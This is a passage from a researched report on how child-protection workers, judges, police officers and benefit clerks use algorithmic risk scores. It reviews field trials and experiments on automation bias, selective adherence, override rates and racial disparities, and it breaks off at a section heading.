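Eiermann and colleagues, who did not help build the tool, obtained recordings of 41 meetings at which Douglas County teams discussed 207 reports. The county had given randomly chosen teams access to the score. Those teams read the family's history, went through the new allegation, discussed it and reached a view before they looked at the score. A report took twelve minutes on average, though one took forty.

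When the score matched the team's own assessment, someone would remark that it "makes sense" or "sounds about right", and the team went on to the next report. Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of workers questioning such a score.

Middling scores frustrated workers. One team, unsure whether the evidence justified a visit, saw a score of 8, which a worker thought was "probably about how we're feeling". Someone in another discussion called a 12 "a very neutral number", and a third worker called such scores "useless". The chart beside the 8 showed that it meant a chance of removal below 5 percent, but the workers discussed only the scores. They may have read 8 out of 20 as slightly under half, and so overlooked fairly good news about the child.

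Workers often had a number in mind before they looked at the score, and sometimes they made a game of guessing it. In one meeting, somebody guessed 8 and got the reply, "That's a fair guess. Umm, 15." After hearing that the family's history was "not too bad", the first person said, "Yeah, I'm gonna stick with 8." Workers expected families with a long history to score high and families without one to score low, and they engaged most with scores that surprised them.

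Workers gave several reasons for disagreeing with the score, some of them good. They correctly said that it was based on the past and left out what the caller had just reported. Four times, teams defended closing a report by saying that a social worker was already in touch with the family or that the parents had been referred to a substance abuse counsellor. In those cases a new investigation might have added very little, whatever the risk.

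Other reasons were guesses about a formula that none of the workers had studied. One team attributed a high score to "the alcohol" without knowing how much weight the model gave to a parent's drinking. Several workers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although the model did not use them. The workers had received three hours of training, but some admitted they had not read the materials. One team closed a neglect report with a score of 19 after a worker argued that the boy was not malnourished and "gets soap to wash himself, even if it's small pieces". This argument may have been right about how serious the allegation was, but it did not explain why the score was wrong about the family's past.

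Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In the first, a team had meant to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, one worker went back to the child's cuts and urged the others to reconsider. The cuts might have come from scratching, but nobody could rule out abuse. In the second, the team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had another report open. One worker, uncomfortable with the score of 20, messaged the colleagues handling the earlier report to propose a single investigation of both. Across all the transcripts, the score was not significantly associated with the decision to investigate.

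This looks like selective adherence, but it is less serious than that term suggests because the workers knew what the caller had said, which was information the model lacked. Still, a team that has already agreed on an answer can easily find reasons why a score is wrong, and the county's procedure had every team agree on an answer before seeing the score. The workers were also in their first months with the tool and knew that researchers were filming them, so they might have behaved differently with more practice or no camera.

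Both changed decisions were in favour of doing more. In the larger trial from which the recordings came, teams with the score were also slightly more willing to investigate high-risk reports. Eiermann and colleagues suggest this may reflect fear of missing a child in danger. One team in the transcripts worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision to close a report "because of the score", but nobody seems to have worried that a supervisor would cancel an investigation because the score was low.

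### Fewer injuries without more visits to high scorers

The trial by Grimon and Mills, in a large Colorado county, tested whether children are safer when teams have a risk score, which transcripts of people discussing scores can't show. It covered 4,681 children over 17 months from November 2020. Teams could see the score for about half of the families, chosen at random, and saw no score for the rest. A family stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. Nobody had to use the tool, but teams wrote down the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

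The researchers then linked the children to hospital records from across the state. There were about 17 injury admissions for every 100 children without the tool and about 3 fewer with it, the 21 percent fall mentioned earlier. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7 times in 100, so this result is only suggestive. An index that combined six kinds of hospital visit, including injuries and exposure to drugs, also fell, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 5 times in 100. In 11 percent of treated cases, workers tried to open the score but couldn't because the system was temporarily down. Those children did no better than the control group, as we would expect if the score itself was helping.

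Although teams with the score did not investigate high scorers more often, Grimon and Mills found that they chose different families within each range of scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when teams had the score, against 6 percent when they did not. Among children whose reports were closed without investigation, those whose teams had the score also had fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards than those in the control group. Investigations could not have caused that difference, so the teams with the score had presumably become better at recognising families who could safely be left alone.

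When the score was available, workers more often mentioned siblings and custody in their teams' notes, and more often used words about time such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Each increase was only about 4 percentage points. Almost all the benefit came from difficult cases, such as those where the notes contained a question mark or the word "unclear". Grimon and Mills think the score summed up a long and messy history in one number, which left workers more time to ask what had changed in the family since. This would explain why the score was useful even to people who did not treat it as advice.

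The explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it by searching the notes for words that might have changed, and they acknowledge that a plain reminder to think about family history might have worked as well. The trial found no clear effect on later reports to the hotline and was too small to show much about removals. Grimon and Mills did not build the tool, but its developers supplied the scores and the random assignments, and they lead the research programme that the study belongs to.

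In the trial, a worker read the allegation aloud and the team looked at the score before deliberating. A score of 18 could therefore prompt the team to ask about the mother's new partner before it decided. In Douglas County, the score arrived after the discussion, when an 18 could only confirm the decision or embarrass the people who had made it. Nobody has tested which order works better, though the experiment would be inexpensive.

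### Morning teams and afternoon teams

Another county, in the western United States, began showing scores to its screening teams in December 2021. A fault in its case management system let teams that met in the morning see the scores but hid them from teams that met in the afternoon. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this fault to estimate the scores' effect. Rhema Vaithianathan also led the development of the Douglas County and Allegheny tools, so the study is partly a developer's assessment of this kind of tool.

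Haim and Vaithianathan found that access to the score made teams less likely to screen in low-risk reports, by about 9 percentage points after adjustments, with a similar fall for medium-risk reports. There was no comparable rise for high-risk reports. They report that the effects were strongest in the early months and then faded, even though teams consulted the score more often over time. Workers may have already learned what they could from the score, or they may have opened it out of habit without letting it change their decisions. The predictions may also have become less accurate after the pandemic.

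The evidence for even these modest effects is weak. The county's records contain about 130,000 observations, each of them one child on one report, but the main estimates use only 6,845. Timestamps from before the tool arrived were too unreliable to separate morning sessions from afternoon ones, so the researchers could not check whether the two had always differed. They may well have, because in the wider set of sessions after the launch, morning teams screened in 48 percent of cases and afternoon teams 37 percent, the opposite of what one would expect from a tool that reduces investigations. Another reported effect, that teams with the score sent fewer low-risk families to the more formal kind of investigation, shrinks from about 16 percentage points to 1 once the researchers allow for the supervisor, the date and the type of report.

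This county's screen showed the score with a colour and a label, from green for "very low" to red for "very high". Haim and Vaithianathan compared cases just on either side of each boundary. Most boundaries made no difference, but cases that had just crossed from orange into red were more likely to be investigated, and to be investigated formally, than nearly identical cases still in orange. The county had not told anyone what to do about a red score. However, crossing from "very low" to "low" seemed to make an investigation less likely, which makes no sense as a response to the label, so at least one of these jumps may be noise.

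### Supervisors with an investigation under way

The decisions discussed so far concern whether to open an investigation. In Northampton County, supervisors instead saw a score while deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial there covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. In the treated cases, supervisors received the score along with the standard case records.

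When the supervisor had the risk score, children at the highest predicted risk were more likely to receive services and to go into foster care, while little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and Baron and colleagues found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

The fall in later reports is encouraging, but the foster placements themselves could have caused some of it, whether or not they were good for the children. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a neighbour or teacher might have reported. Hospital records, like those in the Colorado trial, would be a better test of whether the children were safer.

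The stage of the case may explain why supervisors in Northampton responded to high scores while hotline teams in Colorado did not. A hotline team has a few minutes to decide whether to send someone to visit, and the law may determine that decision if the allegation is very serious or falls short of neglect. Grimon and Mills also found that 30 percent of the highest-scoring children had already had an investigation within the past year, so another might have added little. A supervisor with an investigation under way has more options, such as arranging services, and can use a high score to decide where to look more closely. But only one trial has studied this later stage, so the effect of the stage cannot be separated from the effects of other conditions in Northampton County.

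### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, a single call screener runs the tool and makes a recommendation, and a supervisor then decides. For a time, a technical fault made the tool display some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compared what screeners did with correct and incorrect scores, an experiment nobody would deliberately run on real families. Screeners' recommendations had generally moved closer to the scores after the county introduced the tool, but screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.

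The workers could not see the correct score, so they must have been relying on something else. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) went to the office to find out what it was. They interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors, and watched most of them at work. They worked with the county's child welfare department as external researchers and did their analysis independently of it.

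The staff checked the score against what they had heard on the phone. In one case the score seemed high because the records included the child's father, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the staff sent an investigator because the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative on whom the tool had no data. Screeners also discounted scores that they thought had risen only because two quarrelling parents kept reporting each other.

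These workers had little idea how the score was calculated, even though the tool was about five years old. One screener asked the interviewer which facts it used. The county deliberately told staff very little because it feared they would adjust their entries until they got the score they wanted. Workers therefore taught themselves about the score, partly by betting on what the next one would be, much as the teams in Douglas County did.

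This kind of checking can catch an error that conflicts with something in the call or the file, such as the fact that the father is in jail. It probably would not catch a formula that gave slightly too much weight to time spent on public benefits, for example, because nothing in any one case would look odd. The fault was also a fairly mild test of the screeners. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) point out in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that it affected a small fraction of reports and that the displayed score was usually close to the true one. The episode is good evidence that screeners were not following the score blindly, but it doesn't establish that they would notice most mistakes.

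### Two answers about race

Over half of the reports to Allegheny County's hotline involve a Black child, although only 13.5 percent of the county's people are Black. Researchers appear to disagree about whether the tool reduced or worsened the unequal treatment of Black families.

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions staff made with those the score alone would have produced. They concluded that staff had reduced the racial disparities that would have resulted from following the tool.

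Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool in August 2016. They used 79,725 reports, mostly of neglect, because state law requires an investigation of every abuse report, which leaves staff no choice. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among reports with similar scores and circumstances, the gap fell from 6.4 points to 3.3. The gap in removals within three months also fell, by roughly half, though that estimate is less certain. On this account, workers' decisions contribute to the disparity and the tool reduces it.

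Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison by Cheng and colleagues is purely theoretical, because nobody designed the tool to be used alone. The objection is fair, but the two findings do not conflict. Suppose the gap is 11 points when staff decide without a score, 8 points when they decide with one, and 15 points (an invented figure) when the score alone determines the decision. With numbers like these, both papers would be right, because the gap would be smallest when staff used the score. Grimon and Mills found something like this in Colorado. Without the score, teams there investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and with it the difference largely disappeared. But Grimon and Mills also estimated that a rule based on the score alone would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families than the teams carried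 out. Their trial included only 170 Black children, so the first finding needs repeating elsewhere.

The underlying disagreement is about which comparison a county should care about. If staff will always make the decision, the relevant comparison is between their decisions with and without the tool. But in Allegheny County, investigation is the default for the highest scores, and Rittenhouse and colleagues found the largest effect in that group. The racial gap there fell by 6 points, or about two thirds. The more a county relies on defaults, the more relevant the comparison with a score that decides alone becomes in practice.

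The pattern suggests that the gap narrowed because the county investigated more high-scoring white families, where staff had previously been missing serious cases. An earlier evaluation that the county commissioned from outside researchers also suggested that decisions had become more accurate for white children in particular. People who think the county was neglecting those children will welcome this, but people who think it was investigating too many Black families may feel that the change doesn't address their concern.

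Two of the three authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, disclose that they built the Allegheny tool under contract and still work with the county. This is no reason to dismiss the result, and their access to ten years of records made the study possible. But the result is the most favourable finding about race in any of these counties, and it rests on a comparison over time rather than a randomised trial. The finding would be more convincing if researchers without a stake in the tool replicated it.

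### What made staff respond

| County | When and how staff saw the score | What a high score did |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas | After reaching a view, on a dial | Changed two decisions in the transcripts |
| Large Colorado county | After the allegation, before discussion | No more investigations, though injuries fell |
| Western county | In morning meetings, with colours | Little, except perhaps on entering red |
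| Northampton | With the case records, during an investigation | More services and more foster care |
| Allegheny | Before the screener's recommendation, with a default at the top | More investigations |

Staff responded very differently to closely related models, so differences between the models cannot explain much of this variation. Vaithianathan and colleagues designed the tools in Douglas County, Allegheny County and the Colorado trial, and all three predict removal within two years. The western county's model has the same number of predictors and rows of training data as the one in Douglas County.

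There is less evidence that display matters. Workers in both Douglas County and the Colorado trial talked about the score and ignored the percentage beside it, so workers probably use only the most prominent number on a screen. The jump at the red boundary, if it is real, also suggests that display matters. In Allegheny County, however, the effect of the display can't be separated from the effect of the default. When a report scores 18 or more and involves a child aged 16 or under, the screen shows "High Risk Protocol" instead of the number, and a supervisor must explicitly approve closing the report.

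The default is the best-supported explanation for why high scores led to more investigations in Allegheny County. The increase was concentrated among reports with the highest scores, where the default usually applied. The changes over time also fit this explanation. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the overall racial gap in investigations fell sharply when the tool was introduced and then widened again, similar to the fading in the western county, but the improvement lasted in the top score band. Workers may pay less attention to the scores over time, but they usually still need approval to close a report in that band.

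Haim and Vaithianathan conclude from this sort of pattern that a score may achieve nothing if staff are free to ignore it, so an agency may need to back it with a rule. They suggest investigating every high-risk report unless the team gives reasons not to. In the county they studied, a policy based on the score would have predicted removals better than the teams' decisions did.

Grimon and Mills tested a similar idea by estimating what would have happened under a mandatory threshold, and concluded that teams that saw the score but made their own decisions probably did better than they would have under the threshold. Haim and Vaithianathan judge decisions by how well they predict removal, which the model was trained to predict but the workers were not trying to. Grimon and Mills judge them mainly by harm that hospitals recorded, which is closer to what the agency exists to prevent. Theirs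 is the better test, although it depends on estimates of how children would have fared under a policy that nobody tried.

Allegheny County tried such a default. In the top band, staff closed fewer reports on children who went into care within the next six months, so the default seems to have helped them catch cases they used to miss. There were also more investigations after which no child entered care in that time. Rittenhouse and colleagues think that many of those families may have benefited from the services that followed. They may be right, but they had no data on how an investigation helps or harms the families themselves.

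## How judges, police officers and other officials respond to algorithmic advice

Child protection workers mostly compared the algorithm's score with what they already thought about a family. Researchers have two rival accounts of how judges, police officers and other officials use algorithmic advice. One is automation bias, in which officials follow the advice despite contrary evidence. The other is selective adherence, in which they follow it only when it fits their own views or stereotypes.

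Automation bias is the more familiar worry, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of it in aviation and medical diagnosis. Green thinks human oversight suffers from both too much deference and bad overrides. People scrutinise a case less once a machine has advised them, yet US judges regularly depart from the advice, typically for the worse. Automation bias and selective adherence predict the same behaviour when the advice matches what the official would have done anyway. When it doesn't match, an official with automation bias follows the advice, while one who adheres selectively does not. To test the two accounts, researchers therefore need to know what the official would have decided without the machine.

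### Why override rates mislead

The rate at which officials override the system is the easiest thing to count, but it does not show whether they are rubber-stamping its advice or thinking independently. In an invented example, three benefit offices each handle 100 housing claims. Software recommends whether to check each claim for fraud, officials write down their own view before they see the recommendation, and auditors later establish which claims needed a check.

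| Office | Official already agreed | Official switched to agree | Overrides | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 95 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| South | 40 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| East | 60 | 0 | 40 | 20 |

The software did not change any decisions in North, perhaps because most of the claims were simple. A newspaper might still accuse North's officials of rubber-stamping, since they override only 5 recommendations in 100. South's officials override six times as often, yet they accepted the software's recommendation in half of the 60 cases where they had disagreed with it. East's officials override most often and never give way, but they are right in only 20 of their 40 overrides, which is no better than chance.

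Let a be the share of cases in which official and machine agree when the official cannot see the advice, and b the share when the official can. The override rate is 1 − b. The share of disagreements that disappear when the advice is visible is

(b − a) / (1 − a)

which for South is (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or one half. Even this doesn't prove automation bias. A recommendation may have prompted South's officials to look again at the file and find something they had missed. To settle that, one would have to know how often the software was right in the 30 cases where they switched.

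Kentucky's bail judges often overrode algorithmic recommendations but were still influenced by them. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the median judge overruled the default about two thirds of the time, while Albright found that the recommendation made judges noticeably more lenient.

### Bail hearings in Wisconsin and Utah

Judges rarely write down a view before they see the advice, but researchers can estimate how the advice affects their decisions by withholding it at random. A team from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab did this with the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court commissioners who act as judges at first hearings saw the scores and the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases. They had to choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant out without a deposit.

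Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Commissioners' decisions differed from the algorithm's recommendation in 30 percent of cases when they could not see it and in 24 percent when they could. The difference is 5.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 2 to 10 points.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of the same tool, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges make the first decision without a hearing, based on the charges, a paragraph or two by the arresting officer and any criminal history they look up. They were much harsher than the tool. In 52.7 percent of cases without the advice, the judge set cash bail although the tool would have recommended release. With the advice, the share was 46.1 percent. The table also includes the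 few cases in which a judge was more lenient than the tool.

| | Departures, advice withheld | Departures, advice visible | Disagreements that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | 30% | 24% | About a fifth |
| Utah | 58% | 52% | About a tenth |

Utah's judges overrode the tool about twice as often as Dane County's commissioners, mainly because they disagreed with it more to begin with. The advice shifted roughly 6 decisions in 100 in both places. In *Man and Machine*, a careful review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) mistakenly write that Dane County's judges followed the recommendation 70 percent of the time when they had it. In the case counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues give, 70 percent is how often commissioners agreed with a recommendation they had not seen.

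These are net figures, so they could hide some decisions that moved away from the advice. The same judges also handled cases with and without scores. If they learned from the scores which defendants the tool rated as risky, they may have used that knowledge when they had no score, and the trial would then understate the tool's influence. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges on the Dane County cases to examine how such habits distort the results.

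Most disagreements survived in both places, which is hard to square with strong automation bias. But a small amount of deference could still do damage if judges gave way in the wrong cases, so it matters whether their decisions became more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as a mistake if a released defendant is rearrested, or if the judge sets cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can observe the second kind of mistake directly. Because the researchers assigned cases at random, however, both halves of the trial should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble. Each of those people gets either a signature bond or needless bail, so

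(change in needless bail) = −(change in harmless people released)

and the right-hand side can be counted. The commissioners made about as many mistakes with the advice as without it. On average, then, moving towards the recommendation did not help.

Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that the commissioners would have imposed more needless bail if they had always followed the tool. Their decisions are preferable to the tool's if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data are inconclusive. The extra needless bail is not necessarily due to poor predictions, because a tool with a lower threshold for bail will produce more of it even if it ranks defendants well. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, whereas commissioners without it set bail in about 25 percent.

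*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) gives the final results for the county. The advice had its clearest effect on defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime. Signature bonds for this group fell from 58 to 45 percent, mostly replaced by bail of 500 dollars or less. The advice did not significantly change the share of defendants accused of new crimes before their cases ended, which was 28 percent in the half with the advice and 27 percent in the other half. Nor did it significantly change missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities. Griffin and colleagues suggest that the tool was poor at distinguishing risky defendants from safe ones. They also estimate that bail changes the behaviour of only about 5 percent of those arrested, in which case even perfect advice about bail could have prevented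 little crime.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of the trial, found suggestive evidence in preliminary data that the tool made decisions more lenient for women regardless of their risk, but stricter for men it rated as risky. This could reflect selective adherence, with judges accepting warnings about men but discounting the same warnings about women.

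In Utah, the advice pushed judges towards release. Whether that improved their decisions depends partly on one's view of cash bail. Imai and colleagues find that the worse one thinks bail is, the stronger the case for giving judges the tool.

### Young defendants in Virginia

Virginia's courts began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s. For non-violent felonies, a low score leads to a recommendation of diversion, which keeps the defendant out of jail or prison. For sex offences, a high score raises the top of the recommended sentencing range. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just on either side of the cutoffs. Those who narrowly qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Sex offenders who scored just high enough to raise the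 range got sentences 34 percent longer.

The advice therefore mattered, at least near the cutoffs, the only places this method can test. Even so, judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion. They also seemed to use the scores less over time, which is the opposite of what growing deference would produce.

Stevenson and Doleac found that judges resisted the score's advice on young defendants. The score counts youth heavily against a defendant because young people reoffend more. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old, and they continued to do so when they had the scores. The scores raised young defendants' chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

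Judges' leniency towards young defendants with high scores fits the definition of selective adherence, since the judges ignored advice that conflicted with their own view. But it would be odd to call it a bias, because a judge can say in open court that a defendant is 19 and deserves another chance. Judges were also more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores, which no judge could defend publicly. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that racial disparities grew across the state, but disparities did grow in the courts where the scores had most influence. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) cites research from Kentucky in which judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. A count of overrides would not distinguish mercy towards the young from favouritism towards white defendants.

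The scores moved jail and prison time from low scorers to high scorers without changing the total for non-violent offenders, and produced no robust fall in reoffending. One reason is that many of the people most likely to reoffend were young, and judges, out of mercy, were unwilling to lock them up. Reoffending was also hard to predict. Even a model that Stevenson and Doleac built themselves explained less than 3 percent of the variation.

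One result from Virginia is hard to explain as judges either trusting the algorithm too much or using it to confirm a stereotype. The state's policy on sex offences allowed only harsher sentences, yet sentences for these crimes fell overall after it began. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political protection if they were lenient and the person reoffended, which is similar to Albright's idea of reputational cover in Kentucky.

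### Overrides that beat the algorithm

Virginia's judges could give a respectable reason for many of their overrides, but that doesn't make the overrides accurate. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested the accuracy of bail judges' overrides in a US city. Again, nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released, but cases in this city reach judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar people. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would have detained, and how those defendants behave shows what the strict judges' detentions are likely to have prevented.

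Angelova and colleagues found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The judges in this group resemble the officials at the invented East office. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that there were 62 judges, so the successful group was only about six people.

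Those six or so judges seem to have used the extra facts in the file differently. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that these judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to detain people with an address in another state, although such an address did little to predict misconduct. An out-of-state address seems a sensible reason to worry that someone will not return to court, so judges who detain people for that reason will feel that they are exercising judgement, and will seldom find out that it was mistaken.

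The study is strong evidence against assuming that an override corrects a mistake, but it measures success only by misconduct before trial. It also seems to conflict with the result from Dane County, where the commissioners did better than the tool would have done alone. The tools and the places were different, and Dane County's result partly reflects how often the tool recommended bail. Following the advice more often doesn't guarantee better results either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges became more willing before elections to follow advice to detain, but misconduct barely changed.

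### A recommendation that judges did not notice

Both accounts assume that the official has read the advice. Pruss found that hardly any judges in Pennsylvania had. In July 2020, courts across the state began using a sentencing tool that scored defendants from 0 to 18. After years of public criticism, including fears of racial bias, the state's sentencing commission had stopped the tool from showing judges the score. They saw only a small box on a form, which read "Additional Information" for defendants at low or high risk and "NA" for everyone else. "Additional Information" was a suggestion to order a background report on the defendant, which might help the judge find an alternative to prison.

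Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties, along with probation officers and commission staff. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember a case in which it had changed their decision to order a report. Several asked Pruss to show them where it was on the form. One didn't believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. Another had wondered how the advice would be delivered.

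A small majority of judges supported using risk tools somewhere in the justice system, and many wanted more data at sentencing. Some objected to algorithms, including one who described themselves as "elected to be a judge, not a robot", but the usual complaint was that this tool was useless. Judges had settled habits about when to order a report, and in some counties the reports contained little that a judge could not learn by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or more, and one judge refused to keep someone in jail for another eight weeks because of a computer program.

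Only 15 of the 86 judges whom Pruss approached took part. But those who agreed were probably more interested in risk tools than most judges, so the sample is likely to understate how many ignored this one. The commission's own figures also show no change in how often judges ordered reports. Anyone who calculated an override rate for Pennsylvania would count every "Additional Information" box that a judge did not act on, and might mistake judges' disregard of the tool for independent judgment.

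### Experiments with police officers and civil servants

Court records seldom show what a judge thought before reading the advice. In an experiment, researchers can choose a case where they know what most professionals would think, and then vary the recommendation. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, did this with 124 Dutch police officers and a mock policing system. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendation made no difference to their trust.

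Selten and colleagues point out that such officers can correct a faulty system, but a fair system is unlikely to correct the officers' own prejudices. Their result is good evidence against blind deference. It is weaker evidence of a bias, because ignoring advice that conflicts with one's own judgement can be the right policy. Suppose that an officer is right in 80 percent of yes-or-no decisions and the software in 70 percent, and that their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the chance that the officer is right is

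(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

so the officer should usually stand firm. If the software is right 90 percent of the time, the same calculation gives 0.31 and the officer should usually give way. An officer who follows only congenial advice may be prejudiced, or may just be better informed than the software. Telling these apart requires an experiment that varies the stereotype and keeps the evidence the same.

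In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people received a prediction that conflicted with other information, and they did not follow it more when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second, 904 people were more likely to follow advice that fitted a stereotype about the person concerned, with no significant difference between advice from an algorithm and advice from an expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no special deference to the algorithm, but it also found no tendency to favour advice that fitted a stereotype. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert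 to discrimination.

That explanation is plausible, but a simpler one is that the effect is fragile or doesn't apply to trained staff. The test for automation bias is also narrow because it compares algorithmic advice with a human expert's. People who accept bad advice from machines and experts alike would show no automation bias on this test, even though claimants would be no better off.

More worryingly, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports that professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the experiment with about 1,400 people working in hiring and banking in Italy and Germany. They were not public officials, but a benefits officer would be no better placed than Allegheny County's screeners to spot a flaw that can't be seen in any single case.

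Explanations helped no more in another policing study, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), in which retired police officers and members of the public used a predictive policing system that gave explanations in words, pictures or both. The combined version increased the former officers' trust but did not improve their decisions. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point followed incorrect advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. This comparison depends partly on how often the researchers made the advice wrong, so the percentages would not apply to a system with a different error rate.

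### Survey answers and court records

The experiments are better than court records at showing why someone follows advice, because researchers know which recommendations are wrong and can change one fact about a case while keeping the rest the same. But the cases are fictional, so participants know that no suspect they release will go on to attack someone. They have probably also guessed that the researchers are interested in fairness. They may well reject a stereotype in a questionnaire but follow it when they are tired at work.

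Field data have the opposite strengths. The defendants in Wisconsin, Utah and Virginia were real, and the judges had careers to protect. But researchers can usually tell from court records only that a decision moved towards the advice, not whether the judge overlooked something in the file, which is what a claim of automation bias asserts. A proper test would give real judges wrong recommendations on purpose, which no court should permit. The closest substitute is an accident like the faulty scores in Allegheny County.

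Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence from courts does not suggest over-reliance, which should reassure lawyers who fear automation bias. This seems right for American judges. Selective adherence has somewhat more support, from the Dutch police officers and from the treatment of race in Virginia, but the civil servants in the third Dutch experiment did not show it, and some apparent cases are ordinary judgement. It is much less clear that other officials also avoid over-reliance. Judges are trained to decide for themselves and expect others to respect their decisions. Nine of the 15 Pennsylvania judges told Pruss, unprompted, that judges do not like anybody telling them what to do. A benefits clerk with a queue of claims and a supervisor who counts them may dislike it just as much, but is in a far weaker position to refuse.

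## How working conditions turn advice into the decision

When a clerk has a long queue and must enter an answer before moving to the next case, an algorithm's advice can decide most cases, even though the rules let the clerk reject it. Poland's job centres worked this way from 2014 until the government abandoned the system in 2019.

### One override in a hundred

Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, software calculated the profile from 24 pieces of data. Eight of them, such as age, gender and disability, came from registration. The others came from an interview in which a clerk asked questions that sounded open and matched each reply to an answer on a list. The list for the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 answers.

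The system rated a small group of people as close to finding work, and they needed little help. It put about two thirds of the unemployed in a middle group, which got most of the resources. The remaining 30 percent or so had serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and job centres offered them little, although the rules allowed them some assistance. The Berlin research institute HIIG reports that staff often treated a profile as ruling out particular kinds of help, and that the rules made a profile hard to change.

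The government intended the profile as advice, and clerks could accept or refuse it on screen. Early statistics suggested that they refused it in just under 1 in 100 cases. AlgorithmWatch attributes this mostly to a lack of time to consider cases in detail. Clerks also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change.

The clerks probably did not simply agree with the software, because 44 percent of job centres told an official evaluation that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 percent wanted the system changed. But clerks may have been able to act on their disagreement without a recorded override. A clerk who could foresee the result of an interview could pick a different answer from the list of 22, and the statistics would not include this as an override. AlgorithmWatch mentions that some offices adjusted decisions to suit what the unemployed person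 expected, so the override figure probably understates how often clerks influenced the result.

Time pressure can suddenly remove discretion. In a hypothetical job centre, a clerk works 420 minutes a day. Each interview takes 15 minutes, and questioning a profile properly takes another 30. With 20 people a day, the interviews take 300 minutes, which leaves time to question four profiles. With 24 people, the clerk can question two, and with 28, none. The clerk has the same legal power to override a profile on all three days, but a manager who adds eight appointments may not realise that they have left the clerk no time to use it.

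People also found these clerks' decisions difficult to dispute. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska conclude in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling excluded many unemployed people from job programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the group that received the least help.

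### What it costs to disagree

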